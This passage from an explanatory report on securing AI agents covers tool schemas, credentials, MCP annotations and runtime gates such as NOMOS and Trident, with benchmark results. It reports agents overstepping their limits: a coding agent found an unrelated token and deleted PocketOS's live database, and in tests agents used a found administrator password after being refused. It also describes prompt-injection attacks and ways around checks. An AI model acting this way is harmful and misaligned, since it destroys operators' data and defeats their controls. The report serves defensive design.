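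Chen's results are also the best evidence that prompts work. A single rule, while the model could see it, cut forbidden actions from 47% of episodes to none. There were also none in a larger run with five of the models, where the 95% confidence interval had an upper bound of 1.4%. If the firm's assistant handles 20 payments a year to unfamiliar accounts, then at Chen's rates it would make about nine of them without asking if it had no rule, six if the rule was lost in a summary, and fewer than one if the rule was in view. The firm's results would probably be somewhat worse, because Chen's scenarios were short and artificial, and the users didn't argue with the rule as McCauley's did.

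When instructions reduce the number of bad actions an agent proposes, every later safeguard also has fewer to catch. An employee who approves payments will probably check a single doubtful transfer more carefully than each of nine.

Prompts can also cover situations that nobody listed in advance. A model told to ask about anything unusual in a payment or a mass email might catch an extra letter in a supplier's name, an invoice for work the firm never ordered, or a price in an email to customers that is a tenth of last month's. A program that compares account numbers would miss all of these. But such an instruction is vague, and Anthropic reports that Claude follows specific instructions more consistently. A sensible prompt would include precise rules for the known dangers and a general request for caution about the rest.

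### Who writes the rules and who answers for them

The builder normally writes the system prompt, but other parties can add instructions. In Claude Code, a company's IT department can install an instruction file that users can't switch off, a team can share a file for its project, and each user can add personal preferences and type instructions into the conversation. Whoever writes an instruction would naturally be responsible for its wording. If the firm tells the assistant to pay every invoice on the day it arrives, it is hard to blame the model developer for invoices being paid too soon.

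Whoever writes a rule often can't control whether the model receives it. Chen found that violations depended mainly on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it used DeepSeek's. The builder usually chooses the summarizing model and decides which text to protect, so it is better placed than the user to keep a rule from being lost. If the model receives the rule but doesn't follow it, more of the responsibility lies with the developer that trained the model and the builder that chose it.

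These roles can overlap. Yue, who ran an open-source agent on her own computer, called the episode a "rookie mistake". An employee using a packaged accounts assistant would have much less reason to accept blame, since they may not know the software summarizes anything.

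## What tool schemas and credentials can prevent

If the builder gives the model a payment tool that doesn't accept an account number, the model can't use it to make the fraudulent $4,800 payment to the account printed on the invoice, whatever it has read. The bank also carries out only the operations that the firm's login permits.

### Two schemas for paying an invoice

Both schemas below use JSON Schema, a common notation for describing data. The weak one is quick to write:

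```json
{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "description": "Send money to a bank account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "account_number": { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "number" }
    },
    "required": ["account_number", "amount"]
  }
}
```

Any text passes as an account number and any number as an amount, so the model can copy both from the fraudster's invoice. The strong schema leaves it fewer choices:

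```json
{
  "name": "pay_invoice",
  "description": "Pay an invoice to the supplier's account on file.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "supplier_id": { "enum": ["SUP-014", "SUP-022", "SUP-031"] },
      "invoice_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^INV-[0-9]{6}$" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 500000 }
    },
    "required": ["supplier_id", "invoice_id", "amount_cents"],
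    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The model now picks a supplier from a list, and the builder's code looks up that supplier's bank account in the firm's records. The amount must be a whole number of cents, up to $5,000. The last line makes validation fail if the model adds an input that the schema doesn't list, such as an account number.

| Attempted payment | Weak schema | Strong schema |
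|---|---|---|
| $4,800 to the fraudster's account | Goes through | Impossible to request |
| $48,000 because of a misplaced decimal point | Goes through | Fails validation |
| $4,800 to the wrong supplier on the list | Goes through | Goes through |
| A fake $4,800 invoice in a real supplier's name | Pays the account on the invoice | Pays the real supplier, who can refund it |

Neither schema prevents a double payment. Suppose the bank makes the transfer but its reply never arrives, so the model sees an error and calls the tool again. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the software attaches to an order so the bank can recognize a repeat. When the same key arrives again, the bank returns the earlier result and moves no money. The builder's code should derive the key from the invoice, because the bank wouldn't recognize a repeat if the model invented a new key for each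 attempt. This works only if the bank supports idempotency keys, and it doesn't help if someone has entered the same bill in the firm's records under two invoice numbers.

The strong schema is only as safe as the supplier list. If the assistant also has a tool for editing suppliers' bank details, it can copy the fraudster's account number into the list and then make a valid payment. The builder should leave that tool out and have a person make such changes, which means some delay when a supplier really does change banks. The cap applies to each call separately, so ten payments of $4,800 would all pass. A daily limit depends on what the assistant has already paid, so it needs a check that runs at the time of the call.

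The builder could give the model a tool that saves the email to customers as a draft, and give only the employee a button to send it. The wrong price would then reach customers only if the employee sent the email. Separating drafting from sending achieves little if the model has tools for both, because it can call one right after the other.

Prisma, which makes database software, similarly removed a dangerous option, the reset command, from version 8, according to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026). An agent that can send commands directly to the database could still delete the data if its login allowed that.

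### Valid requests and authorized requests

A valid call can still come from someone with no right to make it. If a temporary employee's assistant requests a $4,800 payment to an approved supplier, the strong schema accepts the request as it would one from the finance director. Other software has to check whether that employee may spend the money.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools, separates these two jobs. A program called a server offers the tools and sends their schemas to the agent's software. The current version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lets schemas use any JSON Schema keyword, including fixed lists and numerical limits. But Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to implement access controls and validate every input.

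The specification gives the example of a shopping cart, where one tool creates a basket and returns an identifier that the model includes in later calls. For servers that check who is calling, it describes this identifier as "a name, not a capability" and advises them to verify on every call that the caller may use that basket. The supplier and invoice numbers in the strong schema need the same check. A server may also show each caller only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, so an assistant with read-only access need never receive the payment tool.

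### Why MCP's annotations are only hints

MCP servers can also attach four annotations to a tool to describe its risks. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines them and the values that clients should assume when a server leaves them out:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | False |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite things as well as add them | True |
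| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool may deal with an unpredictable range of outside systems, as web search does | True |

In theory, a client assumes the worst about a tool with no annotations. According to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), many servers omit the annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults. Clients most often use annotations to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. For example, a client might run a read-only tool immediately but show a dialog before running one that deletes files.

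The specification calls these annotations hints because the server that supplies a tool also writes them. A malicious or careless server can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files. When the annotations were first under review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give them.

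That leaves open which servers deserve trust. A company can reasonably rely on labels its own staff wrote. According to the maintainers, most clients trust a server because the user installed it, but installation is weak evidence that anyone checked the server's labels.

Even labels applied in good faith can mislead a client in the invoice case. The destructive annotation distinguishes deleting and overwriting from adding, and the maintainers advise servers to set it to false for additive operations. Sending an email only adds a message, and a payment arguably only adds a transaction. A server following the definition could therefore mark both tools as non-destructive, and the client might then skip confirmation before two irreversible actions. None of the four annotations indicates whether anyone can undo the result.

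The maintainers write that annotations "aren't enforcement," and they recommend network controls or an isolated environment where a builder needs a guarantee. By July 2026 there were six proposals to change the annotations, and a Model Context Protocol interest group was trying to reconcile them.

### What the credential permits

*MAP* (2026) gives an example of a tool whose credential allowed more than its label did. An analytics server was meant only to read data, but its database login had administrator rights. When the server issued an administrative command, the database accepted it and deleted a table of users' names and email addresses. The database had no information about the server's intended read-only role, so it could not enforce that limit.

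Some setup instructions recommend granting more access than the software needs. *MAP* compared the setup instructions of MCP database servers with their code and found one that recommended full administrator access even though it only read three tables. Long-lived credentials are also common. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets users grant an application limited access without sharing a password.

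For the small firm, a good bank credential would permit payments of up to $5,000 to saved payees and expire within minutes. The builder's code would fetch it for each payment and keep it out of any file or message the model can read. An agent that bypassed the payment tool would have no credential to use, and even a leaked one could not be used to pay the fraudster. The builder can use such a credential only if the bank offers it.

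Giving a token a short life makes it harmless if it is left in a file and found after it expires. The token also needs a narrow scope, because an agent with a new token that permits everything can do all its damage in seconds.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. It hosted its data with Railway, a cloud company, and used Cursor, a coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent deleted PocketOS's live database on April 24, 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* entry.

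*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, is the fullest account. Crane says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It searched for another credential and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request to delete a volume, the unit of storage that held the live database. Railway deleted the volume and its backups without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

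The next morning, a Saturday, customers were arriving at rental desks to collect cars that the businesses no longer had any record of. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest of the data.

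Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and PocketOS got its data back after about two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the data was restored 30 minutes after he connected with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). The 30 minutes covers only the repair after Cooper became involved. PocketOS could not restore the recent data itself, so the deletion was hard to recover from, though it turned out not to be permanent.

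### How much of the account is certain

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Crane published the reply as a confession, and commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, objected to that word. Like the explanation from Replit's agent, the reply is weak evidence of the cause.

The agent also wrote that it had broken a rule against destructive commands. The rule it quoted was about git, a program for tracking changes to code, and didn't mention storage volumes. Crane says the quotation is consistent with Cursor's published system prompt and PocketOS's project rules, but doesn't say whether he compared it with the text the model received.

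The technical facts are better supported because Railway confirmed them. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database*, Abdelwahab says the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine and called the delete function, and that Railway's software carried out the request immediately. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), discussing what is evidently the same case, points out that the story is self-reported but that anyone can test whether one credential reaches both the data and the backups.

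A controlled experiment has since produced the same pattern. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), agents worked with restricted logins while an administrator's password was stored in one of the database's tables. In 106 trials, the agent read text that included the password, and in 24 of those it then used the password. In 18 of those 24, the database refused a change, and the agent then searched the live tables, found the password and made the change as administrator. The database correctly enforced the restrictions on the agent's own login, but it accepted a valid password from anyone who entered it.

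All 24 cases came from two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, so the rate is weak evidence about the stronger models that commercial products use. But Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading model when it deleted PocketOS's database, so a builder can't assume that a better model won't use a stray password.

### Blame and replies

Crane blamed Cursor for advertising guardrails against destructive actions that didn't stop this one. He considered Railway's failures arguably worse, because its design exposed every customer. He called for tokens limited by operation, environment and resource; backups stored apart from the data; published recovery times; and confirmations that an agent can't complete by itself. He also argued that system prompts can't be the only safety layer.

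Cooper described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" that had a fully permissioned token and called an old function without Railway's delayed deletion. Customers could already undo a volume deletion within 48 hours if they made it from Railway's dashboard, but not if they made it through the API. Abdelwahab conceded that the token creation process had made it too easy to choose a token with more access than the work required.

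Neither Cursor nor Anthropic appears to have replied publicly in the first days after the incident. ABC News asked both companies for comment but did not report an answer, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Many critics blamed Crane, and on Hacker News they argued that PocketOS should have restricted the agent's access and kept a backup with another company. Other commenters there thought that Railway should have warned customers clearly about what its tokens permit, or that Crane was entitled to believe Cursor's advertising. Information Age, a publication of the Australian Computer Society, quotes Crane's reply to the criticism that he gave the agent too much access: "Didn't give it access, it found it." But an agent that can read a token and connect to the service has access, even if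 nobody meant to provide it.

Crane also wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to a workspace or a single project, and that PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Railway is right that narrower tokens existed, but their limits apply mostly to where they work rather than what they can do there. In September 2026, Railway customer 0xsikipon reported in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* that a project token could delete a volume but that renaming one required a broader token.

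So if PocketOS's domain work involved the live project, a project token would probably have permitted the same deletion. DigitalOcean's *Scopes for API Tokens* describes a way to restrict access more narrowly than a project token does. Customers can limit a token to a particular type of resource and a particular action, which is what a token for managing domains needs. DigitalOcean also offers a full-access token that automatically covers new functions as the company adds them, so it can become more dangerous after the customer creates it.

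### What each party could have changed

| Party | Possible change | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the model developer | Train the model more strongly to stop and ask when a credential fails | Makes the deletion request less likely |
| Cursor, the application builder | Run the agent where it can't read unrelated files or reach Railway | Keeps the token from the agent or makes it useless |
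| PocketOS, the operator | Keep tokens out of files the agent can read, and keep recent backups elsewhere | Prevents the deletion or shortens the outage |
| Railway, the service provider | Offer tokens limited by operation, and delay deletions made through the programming interface | Blocks the request or leaves time to cancel it |

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) calls the failure layered, since the agent could reach a token with broad permissions and Railway's design exposed the live data and its backups to the same request. That seems fairer than blaming one party. The fixes differ a great deal in the effort they require, though. Railway had already built delayed deletion for its dashboard, and by May 1, a week after the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced it for the API too. This protects every customer, including those who have never thought about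 agents. For the loss of the data, Railway looks like the cheapest cost avoider. Keeping the token away from the agent would have taken PocketOS little effort, but Railway's process gave PocketOS little reason to see the danger.

Crane's demand for confirmation is less convincing if the confirmation is another request to the same interface. Several people on Hacker News pointed out that an agent trying to finish its task could answer "yes" or make the second call. Amazon's cloud service has a "deletion protection" setting that someone must switch off in a separate request before deleting certain resources. The setting would reliably stop an agent only if the agent's credential didn't allow it to switch the setting off.

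Railway also promotes its own MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens, lets users choose the projects an agent can reach and offers only a fixed set of tools. These limits work only if the agent has no other route to the service. PocketOS's agent didn't use those tools but sent its request straight to Railway with a token from a file, and any agent that can run commands and find such a token could do the same. Abdelwahab's claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

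The service provider must also enforce the limits it intends a credential to have. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers in October 2026 stole a credential that Railway's servers used to build customers' software. Railway had meant the credential to authorize only that work, but an internal task-scheduling system accepted it as a trusted login and let the attackers read records of other builds, including some of the secret values in them. Railway replaced the credential and restricted which systems its build servers could reach.

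## Checks between the proposal and its execution

No tool schema can enforce a limit of $10,000 a day, because whether the next payment breaks the limit depends on what the assistant has already paid. A runtime check can. It is software that receives each tool call after the model writes it and before any other code carries it out. In outline, it is a function:

`verdict = check(tool, arguments, state, policy)`

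The state is what the software knows at that moment, such as the firm's payment history, and the policy is a set of rules. The verdict is allow, ask or deny, where "ask" leaves the decision to a person. Suppose the firm's policy allows payments of up to $10,000 a day to accounts it has paid before, and requires the employee's consent for any other account:

| Proposed call | State | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
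| $4,800 to the supplier's usual account | $1,000 paid so far today | Allow |
| $4,800 to the account on the fraudster's invoice | No earlier payment to this account | Ask |
| $4,800 to the supplier's usual account | $6,000 paid so far today | Deny |

A persuasive invoice can change what the model proposes. It can change the verdict only by changing the facts the check reads.

### The reference monitor

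Operating system designers faced a similar problem decades earlier, when programs that nobody fully trusted needed access to shared files. In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson proposed sending every access request through one component, the reference monitor. It had to resist tampering by the programs it controlled and be simple enough for people to verify. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) cites that report as an inspiration for its agent safeguard.

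It is hard to make every request from an agent pass through a check. *AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) lists plugins, sub-agents and protocol servers among the things that can give an agent more abilities than its user expected. A check on the payment tool won't stop a payment made through a plugin that can reach the bank. An agent may also be able to tamper with the check. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could rewrite the files that held their operating instructions, so a check stored in those files would have offered little protection.

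The check can be simple. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) use short functions called gates, which read the database but never write to it or call a language model. One gate blocks a flight cancellation unless the booking qualifies under the airline's rules.

Some published checks are designed to let an action through if the check crashes or the agent keeps trying. If one of Reddy's gates crashes, the software allows the call. The check in *Think Before You Act* (2026) sends a doubtful change back to the model at most twice, then carries out the next proposal unchecked. Kang's safeguard intercepts the first unauthorized change after each user message, then switches off until the next message, so an agent can make the change by repeating the call. These choices prevent a faulty check from stalling an agent forever, which may be reasonable when staff can correct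 a mistake later. For an instant bank transfer, the builder should have the software deny the call whenever the check fails.

### NOMOS: from a written policy to rules

Writing a gate by hand for every sentence of a company's policy takes time. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates most of this work. The software splits the policy document into clauses. A language model then matches each clause to the tools it covers and to a condition from a fixed list that people have prepared, such as "the recipient is unknown". The model does this five times, and the software keeps the rules that most attempts produce. The finished gate uses no language model and takes about three microseconds per decision.

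A rule can either forbid a call when a condition is met or require a condition to be met before the call is allowed. If the software has no record of the user's answer, a rule requiring confirmation blocks the call, but a rule forbidding calls "when the user has refused" lets it through. NOMOS therefore prefers requirements for anything involving consent.

The language model makes mistakes that a person would notice at once. It turned a clause telling a shop's agent to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point. NOMOS catches such errors by checking each candidate rule against the tool schemas. It repaired or rejected 37% of candidates for an airline and 13% for a shop. When Yu and colleagues turned these checks off in a separate trial, 8 of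 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not work.

The gate accepts facts only from the results of real tool calls and the user's own messages. If a planted instruction causes the model to state that the owner has approved a transfer, the gate ignores that statement. A confirmation also covers only one attempt. In one test, a customer confirmed a booking, the booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent silently tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt because the customer had not confirmed it.

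The rules that Yu and colleagues compiled for a bank account allow a payment only if the user named the recipient in the conversation or the recipient appears in the account's transaction history. In the invoice case, they would work like this:

1. The employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice, without giving an account number.
2. The assistant reads the invoice and proposes a $4,800 transfer to the account printed on it.
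3. The gate searches the employee's messages and the transaction history for that account and finds it in neither.
4. The gate returns an error that names the rule and quotes the policy, and the bank receives no order.
5. The assistant can tell the employee why the payment failed.

The same rule would refuse a genuine first invoice from a new supplier. In testing, the gate refused the attacker's payment, but it also refused a legitimate bill that a user had asked the agent to pay, because the account number appeared only in the bill. The employee could get past the rule by typing the number into the conversation, but would then have to notice any fraud without the gate's help.

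A fraudster might also get around the rule by first sending the firm one dollar, because the fraudulent account may then appear in the transaction history as a known counterparty. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which their tests could not measure, and suggest making the rule depend on the direction or age of earlier payments. If the rule considered direction, the firm would count only accounts it had paid.

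### Trident: one payment to an account on file

With NOMOS, the model still reads the fraudster's text, and the gate stops only the resulting call. *Trident* (2026) also limits what information from such text reaches the planning model. It divides the agent among three language models. The first plans and proposes tool calls but never reads untrusted text, the second reads that text but has no tools, and the third writes the task's permissions using only trusted information. A conventional program, the monitor, checks everything the three produce.

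The paper's main example is much like the invoice case. A manager, Jane, forwards a caterer's email with an invoice, and the user asks the agent to handle the email's requests and pay from the team account. Someone has planted a line in the email saying that the caterer's bank details have changed.

1. Before deployment, an administrator has written a root policy that neither the user nor the agent can change. It allows payments of at most $5,000 to the three vendors on file.
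2. The permissions model reads the user's request and narrows the policy to a single payment. It finishes before any model opens the email.
3. The reading model fills in a form about the email. The planner learns that there is an invoice and which of the three vendors sent it. The amount stays sealed, so the planner can pass it to the payment tool without seeing it.
4. The planner looks up the vendor, and the monitor copies the account number from the vendor's record into the payment permission.
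5. The planner proposes the payment. The monitor confirms that the account came from the record and the amount is within the cap, carries out the payment and uses up the permission.

If the planner proposes paying the account in the planted line, the monitor denies the call without consulting the user, so nobody can be talked into approving it. The monitor would refer a second payment to the real vendor to the user for approval, because the root policy allows it but the permission for this task covers only one payment.

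In the small firm's case, this design would send the $4,800 to the supplier's account on file, as the strong payment schema would. The amount still comes from the invoice, so a fraudster could raise it to $5,000, but the extra $200 would go to the real supplier.

Trident also measures how much untrusted text can influence the plan. A yes-or-no answer counts as one bit, and a choice among three vendors counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The administrator caps such answers at β bits and signals about whether calls succeeded at σ bits. With everything else fixed, an attacker can steer the agent into at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible actions. *Trident* includes a computer-checked proof of this limit. The proof assumes that the monitor observes every call and that tools correctly report where their data came from.

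The limit is loose in practice. A typical run on the paper's benchmark used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, and 24 bits allow more than 16 million sequences. The root policy protects the firm's money better because it applies to every one of those sequences.

### How gates compare with prompts

The clearest comparisons use τ²-bench, a customer service simulation in which the agent's prompt includes a written company policy. In the airline part, the tools carry out any correctly formed call, even one the policy forbids. Reddy and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini five times on each of the 50 airline tasks. In 78% of the failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error, so nothing in the record would have alerted the airline.

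Adding four gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same improvement. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate rejected something. The cancellation gate produced nearly all of the gain, and all 161 of its rejections were right. Another of the four was right only 5% of the time, so a builder has to test each gate separately. Gates added little in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced the policy.

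GPT-4o mini is a weak model by current standards, but Reddy and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2. Gates rejected at least one of its calls in 43 of 250 runs, and success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. That result has not been repeated, and the true gain could be close to zero. In the newer *Think Before You Act*, a combination of code and a judging model raised the share of telecom tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 solved in all three attempts from 74.6% to 82.5%. But much of that gain may come from keeping the agent from giving up too early, and results on airline tasks were mixed.

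Yu and colleagues measured violations directly by scoring the agent's actions against a separate set of hand-written rules. With the policy only in the prompt, Gemma 4 26B, a small open-weight model, broke it in 66.3% of the calls that changed airline records. With the NOMOS gate, the rate was 2.6%. In the shop, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9% with the gate.

With the gate, the airline agent made only a third as many changes, and doing less can by itself lower the violation rate. But the share of runs in which it finished the task without a violation rose from 32.4% to 47.6%, so the gate mostly removed changes that should not have happened. The shop agent made nearly as many changes with the gate as without it, and its share of such runs rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. That gain almost disappears if one confirmation may cover several changes.

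Yu and colleagues also compared defenses against prompt injection in the banking part of AgentDojo, a widely used test that plants instructions in what an agent reads. All the runs used Gemma 4 26B:

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Prompt marks untrusted text | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
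| Prompt repeats the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Software removes tools the task seems not to need | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| NOMOS gate | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

In 122 of the 288 attacked runs, the model proposed the attacker's payment or password change. The gate refused it every time, so no attack reached the attacker's goal. That result doesn't count eight other runs in which a planted instruction led the agent to pay someone already in the transaction history. The gate allowed these payments because its rule permits known recipients, but a known recipient doesn't establish that the user wanted the payment. With Llama 3.3 70B, the gate allowed such payments in 11 of 140 runs. They totaled $41,250, most of it in a task where the user had only asked a question.

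### The work that checks prevent

A gate also stops legitimate work. In tests with no attack, the NOMOS gate reduced the share of tasks completed in the four parts of AgentDojo by 5.0 percentage points for travel, 8.3 for banking, 22.5 for office work and 76.2 for the messaging service Slack. The travel and banking losses could be due to chance. In Slack, completion fell from 90.5% to 14.3% because users often ask an agent to act on something it has to find first, such as a link a colleague posted. A rule that allows only targets the user named blocks that link as well as an attacker's.

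By the same reasoning, the small firm could probably apply such a rule to supplier payments with little disruption. It would disrupt customer email much more, because an assistant that answers inquiries must write to addresses it finds in them.

*Trident* reports tests on 45 tasks. In nearly all of them, the agent has to take part of its plan from the text that contains the attack. With GPT-4.1 and no defense, 68.1% of attacks succeeded, and the agent finished 20.2% of its tasks under attack. With Trident, it finished 54.2%. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, and 4.1% succeeded if the user approved everything. With real users, the attack success rate would fall somewhere between the two.

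Without an attack, the agent protected by Trident completed 60.7% of tasks, compared with about 86% for the unprotected agent, and each run cost about 10 cents instead of 1.3 cents. A rival system called FIDES, which asked for approval more often, completed more tasks under attack than Trident (75.2% against 64.4%) when both used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Losing completed tasks to prevent attacks is less obviously worthwhile for models that already resist most attacks. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026), a language model drafts rules, a mathematical solver searches for cases in which the rules break a stated safety requirement, and administrators then review the rules. With DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDojo, these rules cut successful attacks from 6.1% to zero and completed tasks from 87.8% to 75.5%. A firm would lose about twelve tasks in every hundred to prevent six successful attacks in every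 hundred attempts, and most of its tasks would involve no attack. That could still be worthwhile for payments, since an employee can finish a refused task by hand but may never recover stolen money.

Rules also transfer badly to new tasks. On AgentDyn, a second set of tasks, the same agent completed 60.0% of tasks with rules developed for that set and 10.0% with rules developed on AgentDojo. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded in either case, so a builder who looked only at security figures would miss the drop in completed tasks.

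### Attacks that general rules miss

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five general rules on recorded AgentDojo runs rather than a live agent. Each rule flags a type of risky action, such as a payment or a deletion, unless an approval came first. The rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks on GPT-4o and missed 577. They also flagged 29.3% of the 123 runs that contained no attack.

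The recordings contain no approvals, so the rules could only react to the type of action. This explains the false alarms, because banking agents make payments as part of their job, and many attackers also try to get them to make payments. Kekatos and colleagues tried a narrower rule for banking that flags a payment only if the recipient does not appear earlier in the account's records. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection fell only from 79.2% to 70.0%.

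The narrower rule failed in 94% of the runs it had flagged when one line was added that looked like a directory entry for the attacker. The rule had accepted any text in the right format as a record. Kekatos and colleagues then changed it to accept only answers to lookups the agent had actually made, which stopped the trick and left detection unchanged. An attacker who could corrupt the account database itself would still succeed.

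### What a check can enforce in principle

Better engineering would fix some of these failures, but Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves that some limits apply to every check. Ray's example is an assistant that can send email and transfer money under three policies:

- Never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a fixed total to one recipient in a day.
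- Send nothing after the user revokes access.

The check needs a running total for each recipient to enforce the transfer limit, and a record of one event to handle revocation. Deciding whether an email contains personal data takes judgment, and any program or model that does it will sometimes be wrong.

Ray first assumes that the check has every fact it needs and makes no errors. Because the check can't undo an action, it can enforce a policy without blocking permitted behavior only if each violation becomes certain at a particular action and the check keeps enough of a record to recognize that action. The transfer limit qualifies because the violation occurs with the first payment that exceeds it.

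A check can't enforce the rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it has to allow or block the payment before anyone can tell whether the confirmation will come. It may allow a payment that is never confirmed, or block one that someone would have confirmed. The firm can avoid the problem by requiring confirmation before payment.

For judgments that can be wrong, Ray derives this formula:

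B\*(β) = roc(β)

Here β is the largest share of forbidden emails the firm will let through, and B\*(β) is the smallest share of permitted emails that a check can block by mistake while meeting that limit. The function roc(β) describes the best trade-off between these two errors that the available information allows. The formula follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, which implies that the best check ranks emails by how much more likely the evidence would be if the email were forbidden than if it were permitted, and blocks those ranked highest.

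Suppose the best check can either catch 90% of forbidden emails while blocking 2% of permitted ones, or catch 99% while blocking 20%. A firm that sends 1,000 permitted emails a month must choose between about 20 mistaken blocks and about 200. Rewording the rules or getting a second opinion based on the same information can't catch 99% with only 20 mistaken blocks. New information, such as a list of which customer details count as personal, might make that possible.

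The formula assumes that blocking one email doesn't affect what the agent proposes next, but an agent may reword a blocked email and try again. Ray shows that recordings made without a check may therefore not reveal the trade-off in live use, which is a reason for caution about the offline AgentDojo figures. An attacker who can disguise the text that the check reads makes the trade-off worse.

### How checks fail

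Rules derived from a policy can misstate it or leave parts of it out. NOMOS turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that also blocked cabin upgrades, which the airline's policy allows. Of the 40 violations that remained in the shop, 21 were of two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule.

The most worrying faults in a check are those that produce no error message. In one version of NOMOS, a rule about unknown recipients looked for an input named "recipient", but the email tool's input was named "recipients", so the rule never refused a call. All 15 successful attacks on Slack in that version passed through a rule with this kind of mismatch. A builder could disable a safeguard in the same way by renaming one input in a tool schema. An easy precaution is to send the check a forbidden call after every change and confirm that it refuses.

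Even a correct rule cannot stop an action that bypasses the check. A check on Cursor's approved tools, for example, would not have received the PocketOS deletion request, which went directly to Railway. Checks therefore depend on keeping usable credentials away from the agent.

A check on individual actions can also come too late if the policy requires steps before the action. In tests by Kang and colleagues with GPT-5.4, an agent without a safeguard succeeded in all four attempts on 19.3% of telecom tasks. Adding a model that reviewed only proposed changes to records raised this to 20.2%, while their own system, which follows the whole procedure, raised it to 61.4%. Much of telecom support consists of diagnosing faults and guiding the customer, so a check that runs only when the agent proposes a change to the records may have nothing to examine.

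Finally, a permitted action can have harmful content. In one AgentDojo run, a user asked the agent to email a particular address, and a planted instruction led it to send the user's passport and credit card numbers there. The NOMOS gate allowed the email because the user had named the recipient. The small firm's email with the wrong price would pass the same test, since every recipient is a real customer. A check could stop it by comparing the price with an approved list, if the firm keeps one, or by asking the employee before any mass email.

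### Who writes the rules and who has the facts

In a packaged assistant, only the builder can install a check, unless the product lets the firm add one. But the builder doesn't know which suppliers the firm has approved or how much an employee may spend. The firm has to supply those facts and keep them accurate.

Standing rules are still needed when a system works out permissions from each request. Yu and colleagues tested Progent, in which a language model writes the permissions for each task based on the user's request. It let through 16 of 288 banking attacks, all in tasks where the user had not stated the recipient's account, such as "pay the bill, like last month". Nothing in the request ruled out the attacker's account. The firm's policy of paying only known accounts would have ruled it out, however the employee phrased the request.

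Producing rules from an existing policy is cheap. For the airline, NOMOS needed 40 calls to a language model, which cost $1.02 with a leading commercial model and incurred no fees with a small model on the company's own computers. The small model's rules performed at least as well as 16 rules written by people. Preparing the list of conditions and checking the results still takes skilled work, but a builder can do much of it once for all its customers.

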